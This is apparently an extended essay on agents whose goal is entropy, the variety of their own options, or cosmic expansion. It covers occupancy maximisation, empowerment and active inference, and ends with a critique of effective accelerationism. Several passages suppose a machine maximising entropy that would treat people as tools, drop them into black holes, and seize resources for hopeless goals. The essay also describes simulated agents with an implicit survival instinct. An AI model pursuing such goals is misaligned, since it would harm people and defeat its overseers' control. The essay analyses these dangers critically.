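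Wissner-Gross and Freer believed that no simple physical process had passed such tests before. They suggested that causal entropic forces might provide a general, perhaps universal, model of adaptive behaviour. But interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's energies and the horizon was long compared with the time its movements took. For the pole, the horizon had to be longer than the time it would take to swing through half a circle.

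### Objections from Kappen, Marcus and Davis

Hilbert Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula gives no force in the simpler examples. When time passes in small steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. The random kicks in these simulations are equally variable wherever the particle is, so each step adds the same amount. The total is therefore the same for every starting point, and its gradient is zero.

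Kappen accepts that absorbing walls could make a difference, although the walls would then be responsible for all the interesting behaviour. But Wissner-Gross and Freer specified elastic walls, and a bounce only turns a path into its mirror image. This part of the argument depends on whether the particle's state includes its direction. If it does, the paths of two particles at the same point stay distinct when one has just bounced, because the particles are moving in different directions. If the state included only position, some paths would merge near a wall and the entropy there would be lower. The grid agent avoids the problem because its walls take away moves.

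Path entropy becomes infinite if time is continuous. Kappen notes that one can then only compare the paths with those of a reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify. He allows that a hidden part of the system might explain the tool-use and cooperation results, because the entropies of the steps would then no longer add up. His objection is to their explanation, so the simulated pole may still have balanced as they reported.

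The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*. They called its physics make-believe, since inanimate objects don't behave this way. They also doubted that one principle could produce intelligence in general, because chess, language and share trading depend on different principles, and a program that is good at one is little help with another.

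In a 2013 blog post, *Stuck in the middle again*, the science writer Philip Ball partly defended the paper. Physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a rule that real systems may not obey, and Ball thought the paper's rule was a reasonable one to explore. He was less impressed by a promotional video in which Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, claimed that its software could make money trading shares without being told to. Ball could not tell whether the software had made money or had only done acceptably in a simple simulation.

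An engineer can program a robot to go wherever it has the most options, whether or not any particle does so unaided, so the invented physics doesn't prevent an agent from having this goal. It does weaken the simulations as evidence that nature tends toward varied futures, because Wissner-Gross and Freer added the force themselves.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Later researchers treated the entropy of future paths as an objective for a planning agent and dropped the claim about forces. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that agents act so as to "occupy" as many future combinations of actions and states as possible. Their agent maximises

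V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

V(s) is the value of being in state s, E is the average over possible futures, and the sum runs over all future steps t. H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state sₜ, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the next state after the agent takes action aₜ. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.99, a step a hundred moves away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the present one.

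With α = 1, β = 0, no discounting and a fixed number of steps, the formula reproduces the path counts on the nine-square grid, and the best policy is to choose each move with probability proportional to its path count. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets three conditions. Rarer paths must add more occupancy than common ones, the measure must vary smoothly, and the occupancy of a path must be the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

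Machine-learning researchers had already used entropy as a training objective, but mostly as a supplement to other rewards. An agent trained to win a game might get a small bonus for varying its actions, which helps it learn, while the reward for winning still drives most of its behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues removed the other rewards, so that their agents maximise only entropy.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the result on several tasks, including a simulated house of four rooms, each with food in a corner. Every step used one unit of the agent's energy. The occupancy agent stocked up on energy and visited all four rooms. An agent that maximised food mostly stayed near one food source, even though they had added enough random moves to reduce its survival time to that of the occupancy agent. An agent that moved entirely at random starved before it had seen much of the house.

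In another task, a mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The occupancy mouse often lured the cat into running round an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went round clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded for each moment alive went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time. An occupancy agent controlling a cart and pole swung the pole from side to side within a 36-degree limit, while a survival-seeking agent held it nearly upright. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand, walk, jump and spin without any reward for doing so.

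### Why the agents stay alive

When an agent in these simulations runs out of energy, hits the border or meets the cat, it enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave. From then on it has only one possible action, with one possible result, so the entropies of both are zero at every step and the value of the state is zero.

A living agent with nine possible moves can gain up to ln 9 ≈ 2.2 per step from the entropy of its actions. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted total could approach 220. The agent therefore loses a lot by dying, although its objective has no term for death. When its energy is low, most careless moves lead to starvation, after which it gains nothing, so it heads almost straight for food. Once it has eaten, many different moves are safe and it wanders again. Food and survival are instrumental goals that serve its final goal of varied movement.

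Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as an implicit survival instinct. The instinct is limited, since an occupancy agent will risk its survival for variety. It swings the pole, even though an upright pole is further from falling, because holding the pole still would leave the agent fewer things to do.

The behaviour also depends on measuring entropy in absolute terms. If the designer instead compared the agent's variety with the greatest variety possible in its present state, moving at random would earn the top score of zero everywhere. Lying in the pit would earn the same score, because staying put is the only option there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that an agent with this objective moves at random, whether or not there are absorbing states nearby.

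### The noisy television and the dark room

Some designers encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for encountering things it failed to predict. This works while the agent is learning its way round a building, since each corridor becomes less rewarding as it becomes familiar. But in 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues pointed out that if the building contains a television showing random pictures, the agent may stop and watch it.

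A common measure of the reward is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it then saw. If the television shows one of a thousand equally likely pictures, the best possible forecast gives each a probability of 0.001, so every new picture gives a reward of 6.9. A corridor that the agent knows perfectly gives no reward. Once the agent makes the best possible forecast for the television, further learning can't reduce the reward, because the agent still can't predict which picture will come next.

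An occupancy agent can make the same mistake if β is above zero, because it then values unpredictable outcomes for their own sake. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped at random to neighbouring squares whatever it tried to do. Agents with a higher β spent more time there. Agents that looked further ahead were less attracted to the room, because an agent that cannot control its steps cannot rely on reaching food, and those with γ close enough to 1 avoided it.

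An agent that minimises surprise should have the opposite problem. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things keep the surprise of their sensations low. ("Free energy" here is a statistical upper limit on surprise, unrelated to the capacity to do work.) A dark, silent room offers almost no surprises, which raises the question of why such an agent doesn't walk into one and stay there.

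The usual answer is that surprise depends on what the agent expects, and a living thing expects to be fed. In active inference, the theory of action built on the principle, the designer gives the agent a distribution of preferred states. If starvation has a probability of one in a million in that distribution, starving carries a surprise of 13.8 nats, even if the agent could easily have predicted it. The agent also favours actions that give it information about hidden facts, such as whether there is food in the next room.

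This answer gets the agent out of the dark room only because someone has built a preference for food into its expectations. An agent whose only goal was for its predictions to come true would have no reason to leave the room, or Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The answer also doesn't make the agent adventurous. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that, in a predictable world, one standard version of active inference is equivalent to maximising a reward of 1 for each step alive.

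The two problems are easily confused. The preprint *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) describes curiosity in one place as minimising prediction error, which puts the agent at risk from the dark room, and in another as a reward for prediction error, which puts it at risk from the television.

### Empowerment

A third approach, empowerment, has no use for a noisy television. An empowered agent goes where its actions make the most difference to what happens. Its objective is the mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the state that follows:

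I = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

H(S′) is the variety of states the agent could bring about, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains once it has chosen its actions. The agent picks the mix of actions that maximises H(S′) − H(S′|A). In the noisy room, the results vary, but the agent's choices don't affect them, so the two terms cancel.

In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different end states the agent can reach. From the centre of the nine-square grid, the 12 two-step paths end on only five squares, so empowerment is ln 5 ≈ 1.6, while the entropy of paths is ln 12 ≈ 2.5. The entropy of paths is higher because it counts different routes to the same square separately.

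When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested an agent that maximised empowerment on their tasks, it went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. In the cart-and-pole task, it kept the pole near upright, as Wissner-Gross and Freer's system had. An empowered agent seeks a position from which it could do many things and tends to stay there, whereas an occupancy agent goes on to do those things.

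### Work from 2025 and 2026

Alex Kiefer's *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (2025) treats occupancy maximisation and active inference as two ways of maximising entropy within limits that keep the agent alive. Active inference expresses those limits as preferences, whereas in occupancy maximisation they come from the absorbing states.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares the methods when an agent cannot see everything. The agent's world is a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, a full source has a 20 per cent chance of emptying, and an empty one has the same chance of refilling. The agent learns whether a source is full only by standing on it, so otherwise it must act on a belief about the food.

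The occupancy agent travelled between the sources, and its movements became less varied when its energy fell to about half the maximum. The active inference agent also varied its behaviour more when well fed, but a separate setting controlled how random its behaviour was overall. Raising that setting from 0.5 to 10 reduced the entropy of the squares it visited from 2.7 to 0.7, roughly equivalent to spreading its time evenly over two squares instead of 15. It lived longer as its range shrank. At its most cautious, it stayed beside one food source, where it could eat and see whether there was food.

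At a setting of 0.8, the two agents lived for similar lengths of time and chose their actions with similar randomness, but the occupancy agent crossed between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the other agent. So random choices at each step do not by themselves take an agent far, because many of them cancel out.

The comparison with empowerment is less informative because the empowered agent looked only five steps ahead. The sources are eight steps apart, so it could not take into account a trip from one to the other. With five possible actions, there are 3,125 possible sequences of five steps. There are nearly ten million sequences of ten steps, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote considered too much computation.

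They say the occupancy agent has no parameter to tune, but they set β to zero for simplicity and had to choose a discount factor. Moreno-Bote also helped devise the occupancy principle. The evidence comes from one very small world, and they expect the similarities between the theories to persist in richer settings but have not tested this.

Kapelko makes the more ambitious claim that curiosity and empowerment together account for the familiar instrumental goals of intelligent agents, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. The preprint supports this with a list matching each goal to one or both drives, but no experiment. Kapelko also concedes that its definition of agency has "rather weak formal grounds".

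### What the designer decides

Wissner-Gross told the news service Inside Science that Entropica "actually self-determines what its own objective is". Nobody told the simulated disc to use a tool, but the designers included the position of another disc, trapped in a tube, as part of the state, so that freeing it would add to the variety of possible paths. For the cooperation puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer chose masses and drag so that pushing both handles together worked far better than pushing one.

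Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent that can open or shut a fence confining a pet, whose position is part of the agent's state. With β = 0, the fence is open about half the time. With β = 1, the agent leaves it open almost always, because a roaming pet makes the next state harder to predict. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism. It depends on their decision to include the pet in the state, since otherwise the pet's freedom would have added nothing to the objective at any value of β.

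Survival also depends on the designer, who decides what a fallen agent can do. If the pit on the nine-square grid contained ten buttons that the agent could keep pressing for ever, an agent next to it with three steps to go would count 100 paths through the pit and 18 by other routes, so it would jump into the pit about 85 per cent of the time. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote likewise set the value of running out of energy to zero for the occupancy agent, and they note that the value chosen for the active inference agent determines how cautious it is.

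An entropy can therefore be an agent's only objective, and a simple formula for it can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. This is some evidence that an agent could also have thermodynamic entropy as its final goal, as the orthogonality thesis implies. But the agents built so far maximise the entropy of their own options, over states and a time horizon that somebody else chose. The woman with the bonfire wants something different, because an agent keeping its options open would be slow to burn chairs that it could always burn later but could not sit on once they were burnt.

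## What an agent that maximised entropy or cosmic expansion would do

A machine that maximised thermodynamic entropy would keep its options open only if that led to more entropy later. It would be willing to burn the woman's chairs, but "maximise entropy" can mean at least four things, and whether it burned them today would depend on which one was its goal.

### Four goals with one name

Suppose a machine can do only one of two things before it wears out. It can burn a tonne of coal today, or spend twenty years digging a mine and then burn ten tonnes at once. Each tonne releases about 30 billion joules of heat, which adds 100 million J/K of entropy to surroundings at 300 K.

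| What the machine maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The present rate of entropy production | Burns one tonne today |
| Total entropy ten years from now | Burns one tonne today |
| The final total | Digs the mine |
| The sum of total entropy over time | Depends on how far ahead it counts |

The sum over time adds up the total entropy at every moment, so entropy counts for longer if the machine creates it early. (Adding up the rate of production would only give the total again.) After T years, a one-tonne fire lit today has contributed T tonne-years, and the ten-tonne fire lit in year 20 has contributed 10 × (T − 20). The mine gives the larger sum once T passes 22.2. A machine that counted only the next 22 years would therefore burn its tonne today, while one that counted the next century would dig.

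A machine that maximises only the present rate of entropy production does so even if that leaves it with nothing to burn a minute later.

### Black holes

If any of these machines could get at a black hole, it would soon lose interest in coal. A black hole is a region whose gravity lets nothing out, not even light. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, give the entropy of one that does not spin:

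S = 4πGkM² / (ħc).

M is the mass of the black hole, G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and k is Boltzmann's constant. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out the formula in the 1970s, and most physicists accept it, though nobody has measured this entropy. Because the formula contains M², a black hole with twice the mass has four times the entropy, whereas two identical boxes of gas have only twice the entropy of one.

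Stars like the Sun have between 11k and 21k of entropy per proton or neutron, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The Sun contains about 1.2 × 10⁵⁷ of these particles, so its entropy is about 2 × 10⁵⁸ k. A black hole of the same mass has about 10⁷⁷ k, or 1.45 × 10⁵⁴ J/K, roughly five billion billion times as much. The Sun is too light to collapse into a black hole by itself, so an agent that wanted this entropy would have to intervene.

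Merging black holes also creates entropy. If a black hole of one solar mass has one unit of entropy, two black holes of ten solar masses have 100 units each, or 200 together. If they merge without losing mass, the resulting black hole has 20 solar masses and 400 units, so the total doubles even though no other matter has fallen in. Real mergers give off some mass as gravitational waves. If 5 per cent escapes, 19 solar masses remain, with 361 units.

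The gain of 161 units is about 2.3 × 10⁵⁶ J/K. Suppose a civilisation captured 10³⁷ watts, roughly the light of all the stars in a large galaxy, and released it as heat into space at 2.7 K. It would produce about 3.7 × 10³⁶ J/K of entropy every second and would need two trillion years to match that merger.

Egan and Lineweaver added up the entropy of everything in the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us.

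| Component | Entropy, in units of k |
|---|---|
| Supermassive black holes | 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Smaller black holes left by dead stars | 6 × 10⁹⁷ |
| Light, mostly left over from the early universe | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Neutrinos | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Dark matter | 2 × 10⁸⁸ |
| Gravitons, the supposed particles of gravity | 6 × 10⁸⁷ |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7 × 10⁸¹ |
| Stars | 1 × 10⁸¹ |

The largest figure could be too high or too low by a factor of two. *Biocosmology* (2022) explains that Roger Penrose's earlier estimate of about 10¹⁰¹ k assumed that the black hole at the centre of our galaxy was typical. This made his estimate far too low, because the heaviest black holes contribute most of the entropy. The black hole in the galaxy M87 has a mass of six billion suns, and by the formula its entropy is about four million billion times that of all the stars in the table.

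Egan and Lineweaver left out most of the entropy of gravity because it has no agreed definition. They also note that medium-sized black holes, if enough of them exist, could raise the total to about 10¹⁰⁶ k. That would strengthen the case for looking for entropy in black holes.

### What the agent would do with living things

Living things produce entropy too. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on Jeremy England's physics of self-replication, calculates that a single *E. coli* bacterium and its descendants would need 223 generations to produce as much entropy as the stars contain. At twenty minutes a generation, this would take about three days, but by then the colony would weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

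The essay then compares growing the bacteria with dropping their nutrients into a black hole. Adding a small mass m to a black hole of mass M raises M² by about 2Mm, so each kilogram adds more entropy when the black hole is heavier. A kilogram that falls into a black hole of the Sun's mass adds about 1.5 × 10²⁴ J/K. Bacteria can't produce more entropy from a kilogram of sugar than burning it completely would, which adds about 50,000 J/K to surroundings at 300 K. The black hole adds nearly 3 × 10¹⁹ times as much.

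By the same arithmetic, a person who gives off 100 watts of heat for eighty years adds about 8 × 10⁸ J/K to surroundings at 300 K. If the machine dropped a 70-kilogram person into a black hole of the Sun's mass, it would add about 10²⁶ J/K.

Such an agent would therefore value life only as a tool. It might keep engineers alive to build rockets, or breed animals to haul fuel, until it had a more efficient way to do the work. It would treat its own body the same way, and might eventually send it into the black hole after everything else.

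The nearest known black hole is about 1,500 light years away, so a machine maximising entropy over only the next ten years would have to use what it could find on Earth. It would still have little reason to look after living things. A growing forest stores some of the energy it receives from the sun, and burning the forest releases that energy at once. If people were the best available means of lighting fires, the machine would have reason to increase their number, but only until it found a better means.

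### A final total that nobody can change

A machine that aimed for the greatest final entropy preferred to dig the coal mine, but this may have been a mistake. The swelling Sun will probably destroy the Earth in several billion years and vaporise any coal still in the ground, so the final entropy could be much the same whether or not the machine burnt the coal.

Something similar may be true of our whole region of the universe. Space is expanding, and dark energy, which makes up about 70 per cent of the universe's energy, is speeding the expansion up. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy is a cosmological constant, which means its density is the same everywhere and never changes. The expansion then carries distant galaxies away so quickly that light leaving them now will never reach us. This happens beyond the cosmic event horizon, which Egan and Lineweaver put at 15.7 billion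 light years.

In 1977 Gary Gibbons and Hawking proposed that this horizon has an entropy proportional to its area, as a black hole does. By that rule the horizon's entropy today is 2.6 × 10¹²² k, while everything inside it has only about 10¹⁰³ k.

If dark energy is constant, the horizon will grow slightly and then stop. Everything not gravitationally bound to our group of galaxies will pass out of sight. The stars will burn out and the black holes will evaporate, the small ones in about 10⁸⁰ seconds and the supermassive ones in about 10¹¹⁰ seconds. The radiation each black hole gives off has more entropy than the black hole loses. Eventually the radiation will cross the horizon too, leaving almost empty space.

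The state of maximum entropy is called heat death. Krauss and Starkman conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that every civilisation in a universe heading for heat death has a limited time to live. A machine that wanted the greatest final total of entropy would be aiming for heat death, which would happen even if the machine did nothing.

The size and entropy of the final horizon depend only on the density of dark energy. The entropy is about 3 × 10¹²² k whether an agent merges black holes, burns chairs or reads indoors. A machine whose goal was to maximise this final total would therefore have to rank every action equally, including doing nothing.

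Other versions of the goal avoid this tie. The total entropy in ten years' time still depends on what the machine burns. So does the sum over time, because entropy produced sooner is counted for longer. The tie also depends on where one draws the boundary. Egan and Lineweaver's other method follows a fixed collection of galaxies as space expands, and leaves out the horizon. By that method, two black holes that merge before they evaporate leave more entropy behind than two that stay apart. Egan's thesis, *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010), finds that the upper limit for such a collection levels off at about 10¹²³ k, but agents could still affect the total below that limit.

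The entropy of the horizon is also less certain than that of a hot brick. A review, *From entropy to gravitational entropy* (2023), repeats Egan and Lineweaver's warning that the horizon's entropy may be a significant overestimate of the entropy of the universe. If the machine were 99 per cent sure that its actions made no difference to the final total, it would still act entirely on the other 1 per cent, because the possibilities in which its actions make no difference add the same amount to the value of every option.

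### The expansion of space and the spread of a civilisation

Someone impressed by the growth of the universe might make that growth the goal, in place of entropy. It too needs a definition. Cosmologists describe the size of space at time t by the scale factor, a(t), which is 1 today. When the scale factor reaches 2, galaxies that are far apart will be twice as far apart as they are now. The Hubble rate is the rate at which the scale factor grows, divided by the scale factor itself:

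H = (da/dt) / a.

The universe's present expansion rate is about 0.07 per billion years, so distances between distant galaxies are growing by about 7 per cent every billion years. Two galaxies a billion light years apart are separating at about 7 per cent of the speed of light.

Whether the expansion of the universe is getting faster depends on whether it is measured by the growth rate of the scale factor, da/dt, or by the Hubble rate. If dark energy is constant, da/dt will keep rising forever, which is what cosmologists mean by accelerating expansion. But the Hubble rate will fall and level off at about 0.058 per billion years, at which distances double every 12 billion years. An agent that wanted a large universe and one that wanted a high Hubble rate would therefore disagree about whether things were getting better.

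Cosmic expansion does not change the size of a chair, a planet or a galaxy. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares such objects to two weights joined by a spring on a rubber sheet. A strong enough spring keeps the weights the same distance apart as the sheet stretches. Only the gaps between groups of galaxies grow, so an agent that wanted more cosmic expansion would mainly be seeking more empty space.

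People also use "expansion" to mean the spread of a civilisation from planet to planet, which is different from the expansion of space. A civilisation could settle a thousand galaxies without moving them further apart, and the expansion of space makes such settlement harder.

Ord calculates how much of the universe anybody starting from Earth could still affect. If dark energy is constant, the answer is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. (Egan and Lineweaver's horizon is the same boundary, worked out from older measurements.) The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so the sphere contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle see:

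(16.5 / 46.4)³ ≈ 0.045.

Some of those galaxies are receding faster than light. Galaxies recede at exactly the speed of light at a distance of c/H, currently about 14.5 billion light years, but the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) stresses that this is not a true horizon. A signal sent today could still reach a galaxy 16 billion light years away, because the Hubble rate is falling and the light eventually gets closer to the galaxy.

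The radius of the reachable sphere shrinks by about one light year each year relative to the galaxies, which reduces the sphere's volume by roughly one part in 5.5 billion. Some 20 billion galaxies are still in reach, so three or four become unreachable each year. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years nothing will be able to travel from our Local Group of galaxies to its nearest neighbours, and that other groups will become isolated at around the same time.

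An agent that wanted its civilisation to spread as far as possible would therefore want to leave soon and would prefer space to expand more slowly. One that valued the expansion of space for its own sake would have to welcome the loss of those galaxies.

### Whether anyone could change the rate

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, modelled civilisations that spread at a large fraction of the speed of light and turn matter into radiation to power whatever they are doing. This would affect the expansion through an equation that follows from general relativity:

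(d²a/dt²) / a = −(4πG/3)(ρ + 3p) + Λ/3.

Here ρ is the density of matter and radiation, p is their pressure, and Λ is the cosmological constant, in units where the speed of light is 1. Slow-moving matter has almost no pressure, so ρ + 3p is about ρ. Radiation has a pressure of ρ/3, so ρ + 3p is 2ρ. Energy in the form of radiation therefore slows the expansion twice as much as the same energy in the form of matter, until the radiation thins out.

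Olson assumed that the civilisations converted between 1 and 5 per cent of the universe's matter. The largest change in the scale factor and the Hubble rate ranged from one part in 100,000 to one part in 1,000, depending on the scenario. Eventually the cosmological constant dominated, and the expansion approached its usual exponential form. Olson calls the estimates of how much matter a civilisation could convert, and how fast, "effectively pure guesses".

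This small effect works against an agent that wants a bigger universe. If the woman with the bonfire adopted that goal, she would have to put the fire out, because burning chairs turns a minute amount of mass into radiation. She would also want to stop everyone else from lighting fires. Maximising entropy and maximising expansion can therefore require opposite actions.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider civilisations that save their energy until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. Such civilisations might well want to control the expansion of the universe, but probably could not. They could still try to pull galaxies together before the distances between them grew too large. Astronomers would be able to see this happening, but none have. Moving galaxies would also only change where matter is, without affecting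 dark energy.

### Goals that no action can affect

An agent that maximises a quantity Q chooses the action A with the highest E[Q | A], the expected amount of Q given that action. If E[Q | A] is the same for every available action, Q cannot help the agent choose, even if Q is well defined, like the energy of an isolated system.

People do want things they can't affect. Someone watching a recording of last night's match may badly want her team to win, but she can't affect the result. Similarly, a person could sincerely hope that the universe will expand for ever. On the desire-based view, the hope would be real but would give the person no reason to act, because no action would help to fulfil it.

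A quantity that rises by itself can still be useful as a goal, provided that the agent expects at least two available actions to differ in how much of it they bring about. A bonfire raises entropy sooner than a stack of chairs does, so the woman has a choice to make.

This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because agents are seldom certain about what they can affect. Suppose a machine cares only about the final Hubble rate, and thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that enough research would reveal a way to raise it. It has no other use for its time or materials, so it should put all of them into the research. A machine with a hopeless goal could therefore be as active as one with an achievable goal, and as dangerous to anyone whose resources it needed. It would sit idle only if it were sure that nothing could help, or if it thought that every action had the same chance of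 helping.

The agent might consider trying to create new universes, though this would be unlikely to work. After reaching gloomy conclusions about the future of life, Krauss and Starkman mention the hope that strong gravity might produce "baby universes" in which conscious life could eventually appear, but they give no method for making them. If someone found a method, the agent could add a whole universe's worth of entropy or space to a total that otherwise seemed fixed, and this would matter far more to it than any other project.

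An agent that maximised entropy or cosmic expansion would first have to decide whether a separate universe counted. The goal "maximise the entropy of the universe" might refer only to our own, and the agent's formula need not specify this. The agent would also have trouble checking its results if nothing could come back from the new universe. If two possible universes would both grow for ever, it could not choose which to make by comparing their totals.

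### Whether dark energy is constant

The fixed final total and Ord's limits are both based on the assumption that dark energy never changes. Since 2024, measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies, have cast some doubt on this. Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern in the matter, so galaxies today are slightly more likely to be about 500 million light years apart than they would be by chance. Cosmologists can work out how fast space was expanding by measuring how large this distance appears at different periods.

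They describe dark energy by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 at all times. The usual alternative lets w vary with the scale factor:

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a).

Here w₀ is the value today and wₐ measures the change. DESI's team released the results of its first three years of observations in March 2025. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports that these results alone are still compatible with a cosmological constant.

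The case for change comes from combining them with other evidence. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports that DESI's results favour changing dark energy by 3.1σ when cosmologists add data on the cosmic microwave background, the faint light left over from the early universe. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a preference at least that strong about one time in 500. Physicists usually wait for 5σ, or less than one chance in a million, before they claim a discovery. When cosmologists also add data on type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness shows how far away they are, the preference is 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ, depending on which catalogue of supernovae they use. The 4.2σ result uses the Dark Energy Survey's catalogue.

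The Dark Energy Survey team later recalibrated its supernovae, and the significance fell from 4.2σ to 3.2σ. The probability of a chance fluctuation at least that large rose from about one in 37,000 to one in 700. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, tried five formulas for how w might vary and got between 2.1σ and 3.7σ, depending on the formula and the catalogue. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, a review from June 2026, also finds that some choices of supernovae weaken the evidence considerably. The effect is not yet secure because it shrank when one set of supernovae was recalibrated, although it has persisted while DESI's own data more than doubled.

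Some cosmologists are more confident. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, says she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). DESI has now mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and its team expects to publish the full five-year analysis in 2027.

Wang and colleagues' fits favour dark energy that grew denser in the past and is now thinning out. Even a slight thinning, if it continued, would leave no fixed final total of entropy for a machine to maximise. If w settled at −0.9, for example, the density of dark energy would halve each time distances grew tenfold, and the entropy of the horizon would roughly double. This doubling would continue without limit, whatever anybody did.

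If dark energy weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, there would be no event horizon, and the limits that Ord describes would no longer apply. A civilisation that left late might still reach galaxies that are permanently out of range in the standard model. Schilling also mentions the remote possibility of a Big Crunch, in which the scale factor would peak and then fall as the universe collapsed. An agent that wanted the largest possible universe at the end of time would then fail to achieve its goal.

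Dark energy could instead grow denser without limit and tear everything apart in a "Big Rip". Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilisation expecting this should use its energy beforehand. Likewise, a machine maximising entropy would need to get its matter into black holes before the Big Rip.

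## The argument that agents should follow the direction of nature

A machine built to maximise entropy would drop people into black holes because somebody had given it that goal. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) argue that even people without such a goal should support the growth of technology and civilisation, because physics already favours it. Their argument is the fullest recent version of a much older one, that people should look to nature to learn how to live.

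### What effective accelerationists propose

The movement's best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and posted on Twitter as Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and a pseudonymous co-founder, Bayeslord, start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside energy source can become arranged in ways that reflect its history of absorbing and dissipating work. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Two bacteria do this faster than one, so Verdon and Bayeslord regard reproduction, evolution and intelligence as results of a single tendency. They extend the idea to companies and states, calling them "meta-organisms", and describe capitalism as a form of intelligence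 that directs resources to the meta-organisms most useful to civilisation.

Proponents of effective accelerationism (e/acc) say it aims to follow the "will of the universe". They advise letting markets and researchers experiment freely, resisting central control, and eventually leaving the Earth, since most free energy lies elsewhere.

That sentence, however, describes civilisations that find free energy and convert it into "utility", and doesn't mention entropy. The *Notes* don't define utility, but elsewhere in them it means usefulness for getting resources, reproducing and staying alive. Dropping people into black holes would create plenty of entropy but no utility for them or for civilisation. So e/acc's aim is the growth of something alive or intelligent, and entropy is a by-product. In a public debate with Connor Leahy, a critic of rapid AI development, Verdon briefly admitted that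 free energy and growth were not his only final goals, according to the commentary *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*.

### The debt to Nick Land

The idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who developed accelerationism in the 1990s. Verdon and Bayeslord credit him in a footnote. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, Verdon called himself "Landian" in the sense that he thinks capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. E/acc also took some of its vocabulary from Land and his circle, including "hyperstition", which means a belief that helps make itself come true.

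Land and Verdon disagree about the future of human beings. In June 2026 Science and Culture, a website hostile to Land, quoted an essay in which the philosopher Vincent Lê says Land expects that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" and finds this joyous. Verdon is not especially attached to biological bodies either, but one of the movement's founding posts lists human flourishing among its goals. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (2023), he predicts that people will most likely augment themselves with AI and share in the growth.

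Fridman also put to Verdon an argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who agrees that AI development is an evolutionary process but fears that it will favour machines over people and could end in human extinction. Land, Verdon and Hendrycks all see selection at work, but Land welcomes the end of humanity, Verdon expects humanity to prosper, and Hendrycks wants to prevent a disaster. Verdon and Hendrycks disagree partly about what will happen, but Land and Hendrycks could agree entirely about that and still disagree about whether to help bring it about.

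### The argument in premises

The e/acc argument can be set out like this:

1. Nature favours greater dissipation.
2. A growing, intelligent civilisation dissipates more than the alternatives.
3. Agents ought to pursue what nature favours.
4. Therefore, agents ought to pursue the growth of intelligent civilisation.

Physicists dispute the first premise, and black holes are a problem for the second. Even if both are true and the woman with the bonfire explains them to her neighbour, he would still want to know why he should accept the third.

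Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "favours", which often implies wanting someone to do well, as when a mother favours her eldest son. In the first premise, it can only mean "makes more probable", because a physical tendency is not a wish. If the word keeps that meaning, the third premise becomes "agents ought to pursue whatever physics makes more probable". Physics makes it very probable that an iron bridge will rust, but nobody thinks that people ought to help it rust.

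### Hume on "is" and "ought"

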